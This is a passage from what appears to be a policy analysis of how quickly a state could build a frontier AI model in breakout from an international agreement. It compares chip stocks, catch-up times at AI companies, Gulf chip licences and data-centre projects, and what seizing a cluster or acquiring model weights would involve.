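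Even accurate answers would be compatible with a much smaller overall gain, because speeding up some tasks leaves the others as slow as before. If agents speed up a share $p$ of the work by a factor of $s$, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}.$$

This is Amdahl's law. With $s = 12$ and $p = 0.52$, the overall speedup is 1.9, so METR's two figures would be consistent if agents made about half the work 12 times as fast. The figures measure different things, so this is only an illustration. But human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

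At those values, six months of preparation would shrink to a little over three. Agents that did their half of the work instantly would save only about another week. Neither calculation applies to pouring concrete or installing chips.

### Which agents could a state still use?

Anthropic and OpenAI offer their best released models as hosted services, which means customers send requests over the internet to a model running on machines the company controls or rents. The company can close an account, and its government could order it to cut off a whole country. The company could also detect a breakout from the requests, for example if a customer asks for help with a 100,000-chip training run.

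Cutting off a determined user is difficult. Anthropic's distillation complaint described about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, so a state might keep some access through intermediaries. But building a large project on accounts that could disappear at any time would be risky.

The most impressive results also come from models that customers can't use. The staff who reported being 12 times as productive were using an unreleased model. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5.

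Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once a state has downloaded it. The state can run it secretly on its own chips and train it further on its own code. DeepSeek estimates that V4 is three to six months behind the frontier in reasoning, but the gap may be different for long engineering tasks.

A six-month gap currently makes a large difference. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in the six months to May 2026, and the share of research it led rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in the six months to August. A state using an open model six months behind Anthropic's would therefore have a much weaker assistant, but in spring 2027 it could do roughly what Anthropic did in autumn 2026. An agreement that stopped the release of new open models would prevent this improvement, but the state could still use models already released.

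Running the agents would take few chips. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights for each token, which takes about 10¹¹ FLOP. If 200 staff each ran four agents that wrote 50 tokens a second, 80 H100s could supply them at 5 percent utilisation. Agents also read a lot of code and logs, but even ten times as many chips would be less than 1 percent of a 100,000-chip stock. Anthropic has about 30,000 agents working at once on its main internal platform, according to Mint. On the same assumptions, those agents would need between 3,000 and 30,000 H100s.

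The state would also have to learn to use them well, and the leading developers treat that knowledge as a secret too. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would risk giving others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

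### Replacing judgement with trial runs

A newcomer without enough experienced people can make up for some of the missing judgement by testing more options. For example, if it can't decide between five recipes, it could try each with a tenth of the baseline compute. AI agents could prepare the code, watch the runs and compare the results.

| Number of H100s | Time for five trial runs |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 years |
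| 100,000 | 73 days |
| 1,000,000 | 1 week |

The option that did best in smaller tests might still fail at full size, and someone would have to recognise the failure before the run ran out of time. With a million chips, the newcomer could start again and lose about two weeks. With 10,000 chips, it would have to choose correctly after far fewer tests, so an experienced researcher who already knew the answer could save it years.

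## How long have companies with chips taken to reach the frontier?

Several companies that started with a large cluster, experienced staff or both took 10 to 17 months to overtake the best model that existed when they started. By then, the leaders had better models. Meta is the most informative case, because it had chips, money and earlier models, yet fell behind and had to rebuild. Amazon also had plenty of chips and did worse.

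### One index for every company

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

The table shows each company's gap in two ways. "Points behind" is how far its model scored below the best one released by that date. "Months behind" is the time since another developer first scored at least as high. For example, Meta's Muse Spark scored 152.6 on 8 April 2026, when the best model scored 158.6, so it was 6.0 points behind. Google had passed Muse Spark's score on 18 November 2025, so Meta was almost five months behind.

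| Company | Large cluster | Experienced team | Model | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | September 2024 | July 2023 | Grok 3, April 2025 | 5.6 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | Mid-2022 | Late 2023 | R1, January 2025 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Meta, before rebuilding | Early 2024 | 2023 | Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | 11.6 | 7 |
| Meta, after rebuilding | Early 2024 | Mid-2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 6.0 | 5 |
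| Thinking Machines | Not published | February 2025 | Inkling-Small, July 2026 | 12.3 | 9 |
| Amazon | By mid-2024 | 2023 | Nova Pro, December 2024 | 12.8 | 21 |
| Xiaomi | 2025 | 2025 | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, September 2026 | – | – |

Each team date is a judgement about when a company had either hired people with experience of large models or trained large models itself. Most scores could be off by about two points either way, or about seven weeks of progress at the frontier. The scores run only to early August 2026, so they don't cover Xiaomi's latest model.

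### xAI

Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023 with a founding team that included experienced researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but the company started without a large cluster of its own. Its first model, Grok-1, came out that November and was behind GPT-4 in xAI's own tests. Grok-2 followed in August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that it took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, slightly more than GPT-4.

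xAI then used its new Colossus cluster to train Grok 3 with about 12 times as much compute. The new model scored 8 points higher than Grok-2. xAI announced it on 17 February 2025, 19 months after the company's launch, though outside developers had to wait until April. Measured from the announcement, Grok 3 was only two months behind.

This case also gives a rough check on the chip arithmetic. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100s would take 101 days to perform Grok 3's estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI announced the model about 169 days after it finished the cluster, so breakdowns, post-training and testing may have added a couple of months. They probably added more than that, because xAI started training before the cluster was complete and added more chips during the project.

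In July 2025, Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of the best model. A year later, Grok 4.5 was 8.6 points behind, even though xAI was still one of the largest users of AI chips. About half of xAI's founders had left by February 2026, which may have contributed to the wider gap.

### Meta

In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was one point behind the best model. Less than nine months later, Llama 4 Maverick was almost 12 points behind.

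A shortage of chips can't explain this. Meta had about 400,000 H100-equivalents by mid-2024, according to Epoch AI estimates republished by the chart-sharing site Voronoi. Maverick took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which that many chips could supply in four hours. Llama 3.1 405B had used 17 times as much compute. Meta did spend heavily on a much larger model, Behemoth, and used its outputs to train Maverick, but never released Behemoth.

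Maverick also lacked the reinforcement learning that had recently helped other developers. It scored almost exactly the same as DeepSeek-V3, but DeepSeek had already used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1, which scored 6.6 points higher and took only about 18 percent more compute in total. Meta had no comparable reasoning model ready.

*Life After Llama* reports that critics alleged Llama 4's training data contained benchmark answers. Meta denied training on the tests, but Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time, later told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" some results. If he was right, Meta had a milder form of the dishonest reporting that Hymans found in weapons programmes.

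In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang in charge of a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Wang and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rebuilt the AI team from the ground up, which some staff found disorienting, according to Fortune (2026). They recruited from rivals with very large pay offers. Meta was still reorganising in March 2026, when it created an engineering unit to build what an internal memo called a "data engine", according to an earlier Fortune article (2026). Some engineers assigned to collect data reportedly found the work mind-numbing.

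Muse Spark came out ten months after the Scale deal. Meta called it "a ground-up overhaul of our AI efforts", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). It scored 19.5 points higher than Maverick, while the best available score rose by 13.9 points over the same year, so Meta had closed about half of its gap to the best score. By July the gap had widened again, and Meta's next version, Muse Spark 1.1, was 8.2 points behind.

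Meta says it can now match Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins*, a blog post by the software vendor FlowVideo, attributes this to better model design, training methods and data, developed over nine months. If methods elsewhere improved three- to sixfold that year, a tenfold gain would suggest that Llama 4's methods had needed two or three times as much compute as those of Meta's rivals for the same performance. But Epoch AI's estimates don't fit this explanation well, since Maverick matched DeepSeek-V3 with about a third less compute, not counting the compute used for Behemoth.

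Meta changed its leaders, staff, data and training recipe at about the same time, and also spent more on computing, so outsiders can't tell which change helped most. But before these changes, it already had enough chips to train a far larger model than Maverick. Its nine or ten months of rebuilding are therefore probably the best available guide to how long a near-frontier developer with ample chips would take to replace a poor recipe. A state that also had to build a cluster might need longer.

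### DeepSeek and Xiaomi

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI for trading. 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) describes High-Flyer's first supercomputer, which had 1,100 chips, and its second, which had about 10,000 Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. Only four other Chinese companies had that many in mid-2022, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

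High-Flyer founded DeepSeek in July 2023, and DeepSeek released R1 18 months later. The time to R1 is about two and a half years if counted from High-Flyer's cluster, but High-Flyer wasn't trying to build a frontier language model during the first year. Its engineers were already learning to get more out of their chips that year, and Gregory Allen, a CSIS researcher, told Congress that this experience is evident in some of DeepSeek's methods. The final training of V3 took only 2.79 million chip-hours, which a cluster of 100,000 chips could supply in 28 hours.

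Xiaomi, best known for its phones, started later. Chinese media reported in December 2024 that it was building a cluster of about 10,000 chips. The company released its first MiMo model, with 7 billion weights, in April 2025, a 309-billion-weight model that December, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro in September 2026, 17 months after the first. Xiaomi could start from DeepSeek's published methods, and it recruited Luo Fuli, a former DeepSeek researcher, to lead the work. Her experience may have saved months of failed experiments, but there is no similar company without such a hire to compare Xiaomi with.

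### Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon announced its first Titan language models in April 2023. Twenty months later, its new Nova Pro still scored lower than GPT-4 had in March 2023.

By mid-2024, Amazon had about 290,000 H100-equivalents, according to Voronoi, not counting chips it designed itself. Epoch AI estimates that training Amazon's Nova Pro model took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which those chips could do in about 14 hours. Amazon rented most of its chips to cloud customers. It had little need to build the best model itself because it had invested billions in Anthropic and could sell Anthropic's models.

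But limited ambition doesn't fully explain the result. DeepSeek released V3 three weeks after Nova Pro. By Epoch AI's estimates, V3 used just over half as much compute as Nova Pro and scored 9 points higher. Nova Pro's score is unusually uncertain, but even the top of its range is below the bottom of V3's. The compute estimates are rough, and Amazon may have traded some quality for a cheaper model. Even so, Amazon's training methods or data were probably worse than DeepSeek's, and better methods would have helped it, as would more chips.

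Microsoft is a poor test of how long catching up takes. It had about 660,000 H100-equivalents by mid-2024, including those that OpenAI used, and it could sell OpenAI's models. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has said the company's contract with OpenAI kept it from pursuing the most advanced AI independently until late 2025. Its slow progress before then may reflect that contract more than technical difficulty.

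Most of the largest owners of AI chips have not built the leading models. Five US companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Google is the only one of the five whose models have led the index since GPT-4. The other leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all their chips. Together with xAI, they probably had less than a quarter of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

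### DeepSeek's case that chips were the constraint

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long blamed a shortage of chips. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said in an earlier remark quoted by IFP. He said the problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips.

In July 2026, what appeared to be minutes of a meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang, and investors leaked. He reportedly said that every difference in talent, capabilities and applications between DeepSeek and its US rivals was due to computing power, according to Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. According to the minutes, DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leaders and had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months.

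Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Zhang wrote. Bloomberg hadn't verified the leaked transcript either, but its sources said DeepSeek suspended a second funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by reports of his comments (The Business Times, *DeepSeek suspends fundraising after founder’s alleged US-China AI comments go viral*). That makes the leak more credible, but it doesn't show that every figure in it is right.

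Liang reportedly said that the largest AI models use about 800 billion weights at a time, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one even if it spent all of its new funding, about $7.4 billion, on computing. The second claim looks too strong. Training such a model on 33 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used for V4, would take 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company's 20,000 chips could do that in about 229 days at 40 percent utilisation. At the $2 per chip-hour that Allen uses, the run would cost about $220 million. Liang's claim makes more sense if he included experiments, post-training and enough chips to serve the model to customers.

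According to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, a translation of an unofficial recording, Liang also said that expanding data labelling takes time, regardless of how much money or how many chips a company has. He said that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data. Chinese developers had been doing this work seriously for only about half a year, he said, and he expected them to need up to another year. He also said that high-quality data was too expensive for DeepSeek, so he may have thought both time and money mattered.

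How far DeepSeek lags also depends on the test. On Epoch AI's index, V4-Pro was between eight and nine months behind when it came out in April 2026, while DeepSeek's own report put its lag in reasoning at three to six months. Similarly, *How far behind are open models* finds that open models in general are about four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones, which developers can't train for as easily.

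xAI's experience supports Liang in one respect, because plenty of chips can make up for less efficient methods. Grok 3 used about 100 times as much compute as the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 and scored 2 points higher. Neither model was trained to reason at length. A less efficient developer can therefore get close to the frontier if it has enough chips and uses them on one large run. But Liang's explanation fails for Meta and Amazon, which had far more chips than DeepSeek and released weaker models.

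### How a state's attempt would differ

The frontier kept advancing while these companies worked. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the typical leader has stayed on top for about seven weeks. An agreement that paused development would give a state a fixed target, so the next table shows how long four developers took to release a model that beat the best score from when they started.

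| Developer | Start | Best model at the start | First release to beat it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, rebuilding | June 2025 | o3-pro | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 10 months |
| xAI | July 2023 | GPT-4 | Grok-2, August 2024 | 13 months |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | GPT-4 | V3, December 2024 | 17 months |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | o1 | Inkling-Small, July 2026 | 17 months |

Developers may have reached the target before they released a model, so the true times could be shorter. Grok-2's score comes from an updated December 2024 version, which makes xAI's time less certain. Amazon would have no entry because Nova Pro hadn't beaten GPT-4 after 20 months. All four developers could learn from stronger models that came out while they worked. A state might have fewer new methods and models to copy during a pause.

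These companies also had advantages that a state in breakout might lose. They could recruit experts openly, buy support from suppliers and rent extra chips. Export controls made DeepSeek a partial exception. It trained V3 and R1 largely on Nvidia chips that it could buy legally, but The Information later reported that it was using several thousand smuggled chips to develop its next major model.

The list leaves out developers that gave up or never released a notable model, so it probably makes catching up look easier than it is. But some companies drop out for commercial reasons that wouldn't stop a state. Inflection AI, a start-up founded in 2022, said in March 2024 that its latest model came close to GPT-4, but most of its staff left for Microsoft that same month. A government could have kept such a team working even if it had no customers.

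## Why do Gulf states with chips lack frontier models?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia each have US permission to import enough chips for the baseline run. But the first of these chips arrived only in late 2025 and 2026, and US companies will own or use many of the chips planned for the region. A shortage of chips can't be the whole explanation, because in 2023 an Emirati institute trained a model with slightly more compute than DeepSeek later used for V3, and then turned to smaller models.

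### From announcements to running chips

The Gulf's main chip buyers are G42, an Abu Dhabi company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, and Humain, which Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. Both countries announced huge purchases that month, when President Donald Trump visited. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) cites reports that the UAE could import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with 20 percent going to G42 and the rest to US companies building data centres there. Humain later announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, according to Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA*.

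The licences cover far fewer chips. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, from November 2025, allows G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. A GB300's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is roughly 2.5 times that of an H100, so each licence covers up to about 87,500 H100-equivalents. One company's full allowance would finish the baseline run in 165 days if the chips were on a single network and ran at 40 percent utilisation without breakdowns.

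Deliveries took longer still. The UAE's ambassador to Washington announced the first batch on 8 May 2026, a year after the original deal, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026). Humain received its first shipment around the end of 2025. By early September 2026 it was selling cloud computing on Nvidia's B300 chips, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*, and was also using AMD chips.

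| Project | Announced | Licensed | Delivered | Running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | About 100,000 chips a year (reported) | Up to 35,000 GB300s | First batch by May 2026 | Number not public |
| Stargate UAE | 1 gigawatt | No separate figure | Number not public | First 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
| Humain | Up to 600,000 chips over three years | Up to 35,000 GB300s | First batch around the end of 2025 | Nvidia and AMD chips, number not public |
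| Microsoft in the UAE | – | About 26,000 H100-equivalents | About 7,000 H100-equivalents by November 2025 | Serving customers |

The Microsoft row converts figures that Microsoft gave in A100-equivalents. The company had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE and had licences to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more.

Humain's latest order is a better guide to what it might soon have running. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that about 6,000 B300s should start arriving in the last quarter of 2026, followed by 21,000 newer chips from mid-2027. An unnamed US client will get 50 of the later batch's 70 megawatts, or about 15,000 chips, which leaves about 12,000 of the order's 27,000 chips for Humain's own cloud. The 6,000 B300s alone would take more than two and a half years to complete the baseline run.

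Humain's target for 2027 is 1.7 gigawatts of capacity, 20 times the size of this order, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). An analyst who used the announced figures would therefore greatly overestimate how many chips Saudi Arabia could use for a breakout today.

Stargate UAE, near Abu Dhabi, is the largest single project. Its first 200 megawatts could power about 86,000 B300s if each uses as much electricity as Humain's, enough chips to finish the baseline run in about 68 days. But G42 (2025) said it was building the cluster for OpenAI, and that its own export licence would speed up projects including Stargate. So even some of the chips licensed to G42 may serve OpenAI.

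### What the Iran war damaged and delayed

Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon had not fully restored its cloud services in the region by September, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has also come under attack.

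There is no public report of damage to Stargate. Khazna, the company building its data centres, said in August that the war had not delayed deliveries because hundreds of pieces of equipment were already on site. Stargate's two 100-megawatt buildings had walls and roofs within about a year of the announcement (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026). Khazna was trying to reassure customers, so its account is not independent. In February, G42's chief executive predicted that the UAE would be adding 200 to 500 megawatts every quarter by the summer (Saseendran, *UAE unveils world's largest AI chip with 4 trillion transistors*, 2026). In late October, it was unclear how far work on the 1-gigawatt Stargate cluster had progressed (The National, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, 2026).

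The war has affected later plans more clearly. Stargate is the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus, and Reuters' sources say the UAE will probably split the rest among several sites, some underground. Each site would need its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. Splitting up the chips would also make them less useful for a frontier training run.

Saudi Arabia postponed a major investment conference after a Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport killed at least 13 people on 10 October. Humain announced its new Nvidia order 12 days later, so the attack evidently didn't stop the company's expansion.

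### Who controls the chips?

Many of the chips in the Gulf belong to foreign companies that operate there. Microsoft uses its UAE chips to serve models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others. An earlier export licence for the UAE covered only data centres run by US companies and allowed no chips for G42, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*. In Saudi Arabia, Amazon plans to install and manage up to 150,000 Nvidia chips in Riyadh, and xAI plans a data centre of more than 500 megawatts.

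G42 and Humain have more control over chips they buy themselves, but the US government requires both companies to meet security and reporting requirements, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau monitors them. The full terms are not public, so it is unclear whether either company could train a frontier model without asking the US government. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raises the idea of publishing the terms.

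More is known about how G42 intends to comply. G42 keeps its licensed chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, with restricted access, staff screening, continuous logging and separation from other systems. It also plans to verify where the chips are and to track their use cryptographically. If US officials could check those records independently, a training run on tens of thousands of chips would be hard to hide. But if G42 alone produced the records, an Emirati government that ordered such a run could also order G42 to falsify them.

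The Saudi arrangements may differ from the UAE's. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* finds that the Gulf partnerships vary significantly in how much operational control the United States has and how clear the rules are. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for US technology, but Egan wrote in 2025 that Saudi Arabia had made no comparable break and still used Huawei as its main supplier of 5G equipment.

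### What seizure would involve

Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* raises the possibility of a Gulf state trying to seize the chips. The host government's police or army could easily take the buildings, but making the cluster work for a new owner would be harder.

The operator controls the administrators' accounts and can close them from abroad. While the site is connected, the operator may also be able to erase data or shut down servers. The state would need to cut the outside connection quickly, then regain control of every server and network switch. Each server typically contains a small management computer that can restart it and reinstall its software, so engineers would have to reset that too. They would also have to rebuild the storage system and the software that assigns jobs to chips.

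No state is known to have seized a large AI cluster, so any estimate of the time needed is a guess. A few weeks seems plausible if local engineers already ran the site and kept working. It could take several months if foreign staff had done most of the work and left. Microsoft has almost 1,000 employees and related staff in the UAE, but fewer than 100 of the employees are engineers, and not all of those engineers run data centres.

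Seized chips would probably keep working. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. A commentary in the Washington Examiner proposes a firmware update that would let chips confirm their rough location by exchanging signals with trusted data centres. Those checks could catch smuggling, but a seized chip would still be in its approved location. Losing contact with the chips would raise an alarm, but the operator and the US government would know about the seizure anyway.

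A state couldn't seize a cluster secretly, so other states could start responding immediately. If restarting the cluster took six weeks and the baseline run took 68 days, they would have almost four months before pre-training finished. In that time, they could cut off software licences, spare parts and technical support. The state could keep the cluster running for a few months with parts from idle servers, but it would struggle to maintain it for years or replace it with newer chips.

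The wider consequences of seizing US-owned chips would be much more serious. Gulf states depend on US approval for future chips, and the UAE relies on US military support while Iran threatens its data centres. A seizure beside a base full of US troops would put both the approval and the support at risk. A quiet attempt to build a frontier model on chips that G42 or Humain already owned seems more likely, but both seem unlikely while these governments want more US technology.

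A seized site might also contain the weights of the models it was serving, unless the operator erased them in time. Yusuf Mahmood, a researcher at RAND, told Transformer that weights would be "significantly harder to adequately secure" abroad.

### Falcon, Jais, K2 and ALLaM

The Gulf states have some experience training models. Abu Dhabi's government-funded Technology Innovation Institute (TII) develops the Falcon models. MBZUAI, an AI university in the same city, leads development of the K2 models and worked with G42 and the US chip company Cerebras on Jais, an Arabic and English model. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority started ALLaM, which Humain now develops.

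The table gives estimates of pre-training compute based on published model sizes and token counts, at 6 FLOPs per weight per token. The last column shows how long the same work would take on 100,000 H100s at 40 percent utilisation.

| Model | Released | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 13B | August 2023 | 13 billion | 0.4 trillion | 3 × 10²² | 13 minutes |
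| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | 26 hours |
| K2-65B | May 2024 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | 4 hours |
| ALLaM 7B | 2024–25 | 7 billion | 5.2 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ | 1.5 hours |
| Falcon-H1 34B | May 2025 | 34 billion | 18 trillion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 26 hours |
| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 35 hours |

Among Gulf models, Falcon 180B came closest to the frontier of its day. TII trained it on up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon and released it six months after GPT-4. It scored about 70 percent on MMLU, against 86 percent for GPT-4, which had used about five times as much compute. Twenty months later, TII released Falcon-H1, whose largest version used about as much training compute as Falcon 180B. On its long-term trend, frontier training compute would have grown about 15-fold in that time. TII compared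 Falcon-H1 mainly with open models of up to about 72 billion weights, not with the best closed models.

K2, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2, is more open than most models because MBZUAI and its partners publish its code, data and training records, as Ai2 does for Olmo. A 2025 version, K2 Think, added reasoning training to a 32-billion-weight model from Alibaba. Its developers reported a score of 81 percent on a 2025 mathematics competition, while OpenAI reported about 95 percent for GPT-5. Researchers at ETH Zurich objected that the evaluation gave K2 Think several attempts per question and that its training data included problems from some of the other tests. Its true gap to the frontier was therefore probably wider, and much of its ability came from Alibaba's pre-training.

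Jais and ALLaM have a different purpose, which is to handle Arabic well. Arabic makes up a small share of the web text that most developers use. G42 and its partners trained the first Jais on a Cerebras supercomputer in California. Several early versions of ALLaM started from Meta's Llama 2, although the 7-billion-weight model in the table did not. ALLaM now underlies Humain Chat, an Arabic assistant that Humain developed with help from Nvidia's open Nemotron models, according to Amwal.

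### Chips, staff, timing or choice?

US export rules did hold the Gulf states back. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* reports that Gulf officials hoped Trump would provide chips that G42 or Humain could use to train their own frontier models, but the chips did not arrive at first. xAI announced Grok 3 about 169 days after it finished its first cluster. G42 has had its licensed chips for only slightly longer than that, and nobody outside the company knows how many are running. Even if G42 were trying to build a frontier model, it would be too early to expect one.

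But a developer doesn't need chips in its own country. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, and TII did the same for Falcon. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that training runs depend far less on location than some other AI work does. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 100,000 H100s for the baseline run would cost about $700 million, and the UAE's national security adviser reportedly controls $1.5 trillion in sovereign wealth. Money was therefore not the obstacle, though a cloud company might not have had that many chips free, and the US government might have objected.

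DeepSeek-V3 is further evidence against a lack of chips as the explanation. It beat GPT-4 using about 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, less than Falcon 180B, Falcon-H1 or K2-V2 used. Better methods explain some of the difference, since Falcon 180B came out 15 months before V3. But Falcon-H1 came out five months after V3, and TII could read DeepSeek's published methods. TII also chose a smaller model that customers could run on less hardware, whereas V3 had 671 billion weights, though it used only 37 billion of them for each token.

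The UAE did not start late either. Its Falcon 180B model came out two months after xAI and DeepSeek were founded. A late start is a more plausible explanation for Saudi Arabia, where Humain began only in May 2025 and received its first Nvidia chips about seven months later.

A shortage of experienced staff probably matters more for both countries. TII's main paper on the Falcon models lists only 14 authors. Several came from LightOn, a French AI company, and three of those later left to found the start-up Adaptive ML. Another, who had led the work on Falcon's web text, moved to Hugging Face and helped build FineWeb, a public dataset. TII's early success depended partly on a small group of visitors, who took much of what they had learned with them when they left. MBZUAI has since opened a lab in Silicon Valley, which suggests it finds some researchers easier to hire there than in Abu Dhabi.

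Gulf governments and companies have also chosen to put most of their effort into other things, such as renting out computing capacity. Humain signs up customers before it builds, then uses the expected income to raise money. Nebius, a cloud company, has provisionally agreed to take up to half of the first 100 megawatts at one planned Saudi campus. Humain wants to rely less on its shareholders, and a long experimental programme would bring in no rent. In November 2026, it arranged up to 1.1 billion riyals (about $290 million) of finance for 25 megawatts of chips, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. A lender would presumably rather finance chips with paying customers than chips reserved for trial runs.

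The UAE increasingly buys access to US models, too. In November 2026, its national oil company, ADNOC, and G42 announced a partnership to use OpenAI's models for planning and trading, even though ADNOC already had an AI system based on a 70-billion-weight model, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). Amazon and Microsoft made a similar choice when they sold their partners' models.

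That choice may partly reflect what Washington allowed. US officials could more easily promise chips to a country that hosted OpenAI than to one that tried to compete with it. Egan similarly recommends giving partners useful applications and less powerful clusters so that they have less reason to want their own frontier-scale computing. She also reports that the UAE's national security adviser may be a true believer in human-level AI, so the UAE's preference could change if it expected to lose access to US models.

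### What money could buy, and how fast

The table shows roughly how long each step would take a Gulf government that decided to build a frontier model with US consent. The figures for chips and construction come from the Gulf projects, and the rest are guesses based on other developers' experience.

| Missing input | Quickest source | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Large stock of chips at home | US licence and purchase | 6–12 months for a first batch |
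| Chips elsewhere | Rental from a cloud company | Weeks to months, if enough are free |
| 200-megawatt data centre | New construction | About 18 months |
| 20–40 people with experience of large runs | Recruitment, or purchase of a start-up | 3–12 months |
| Software, data and recipe | Public releases, adapted by TII or MBZUAI | 2–6 months |
| Experience with 100,000 chips | Trial runs | 2–6 months after the cluster works |

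Several of these steps can overlap. G42 chose the land for the Abu Dhabi campus in June 2025, and its partners could have spent the construction period hiring and testing training recipes on smaller clusters. TII and MBZUAI have already done some of this preparation, which puts the UAE between a newcomer and a near-frontier developer. Saudi Arabia is closer to a newcomer, although it could recruit abroad or pay a foreign developer to train a model with it.

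A shortage of electricity is less likely to delay the Gulf states than a US developer. At its full gigawatt, Stargate would use almost three times as much power as all UAE data centres did in 2025, according to The National. But the UAE is building a 1-gigawatt gas plant for data centres and a solar and battery project of similar output, due in 2027. Humain also has financing for grid connections that could eventually serve up to 1 gigawatt of computing equipment.

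Mixed hardware could be another obstacle. Humain uses chips from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, and G42 plans to use Cerebras chips alongside others at its campus. Different chips suit different customers, but engineers would struggle to combine them in one synchronized training run.

Without US consent, both countries would lose the quickest source for most of the inputs in the table. Cloud companies could refuse to rent them chips, new shipments would stop, and many foreign engineers would leave. The two countries could still download public software and data, and would keep any local staff they had trained. A Gulf government that wanted the option of a breakout would therefore do best to gain experience first, through a legitimate frontier project, while still on good terms with Washington.

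## Do acquired model weights remove the wait?

A state that obtains the weights of a finished model doesn't need the training run, the data or most of the recipe, and could have the model working within weeks. The best models that anyone can download are roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones, while a stolen closed model could be at the frontier. Either way, the state gets one model, and to train a better one it would still need a large cluster, data, a recipe and experienced staff.

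### What a user needs

To run a finished model, a user needs the weights, a description of the architecture, suitable chips, and software that does the calculations in the right order. Developers of open models usually publish all of these except the chips.

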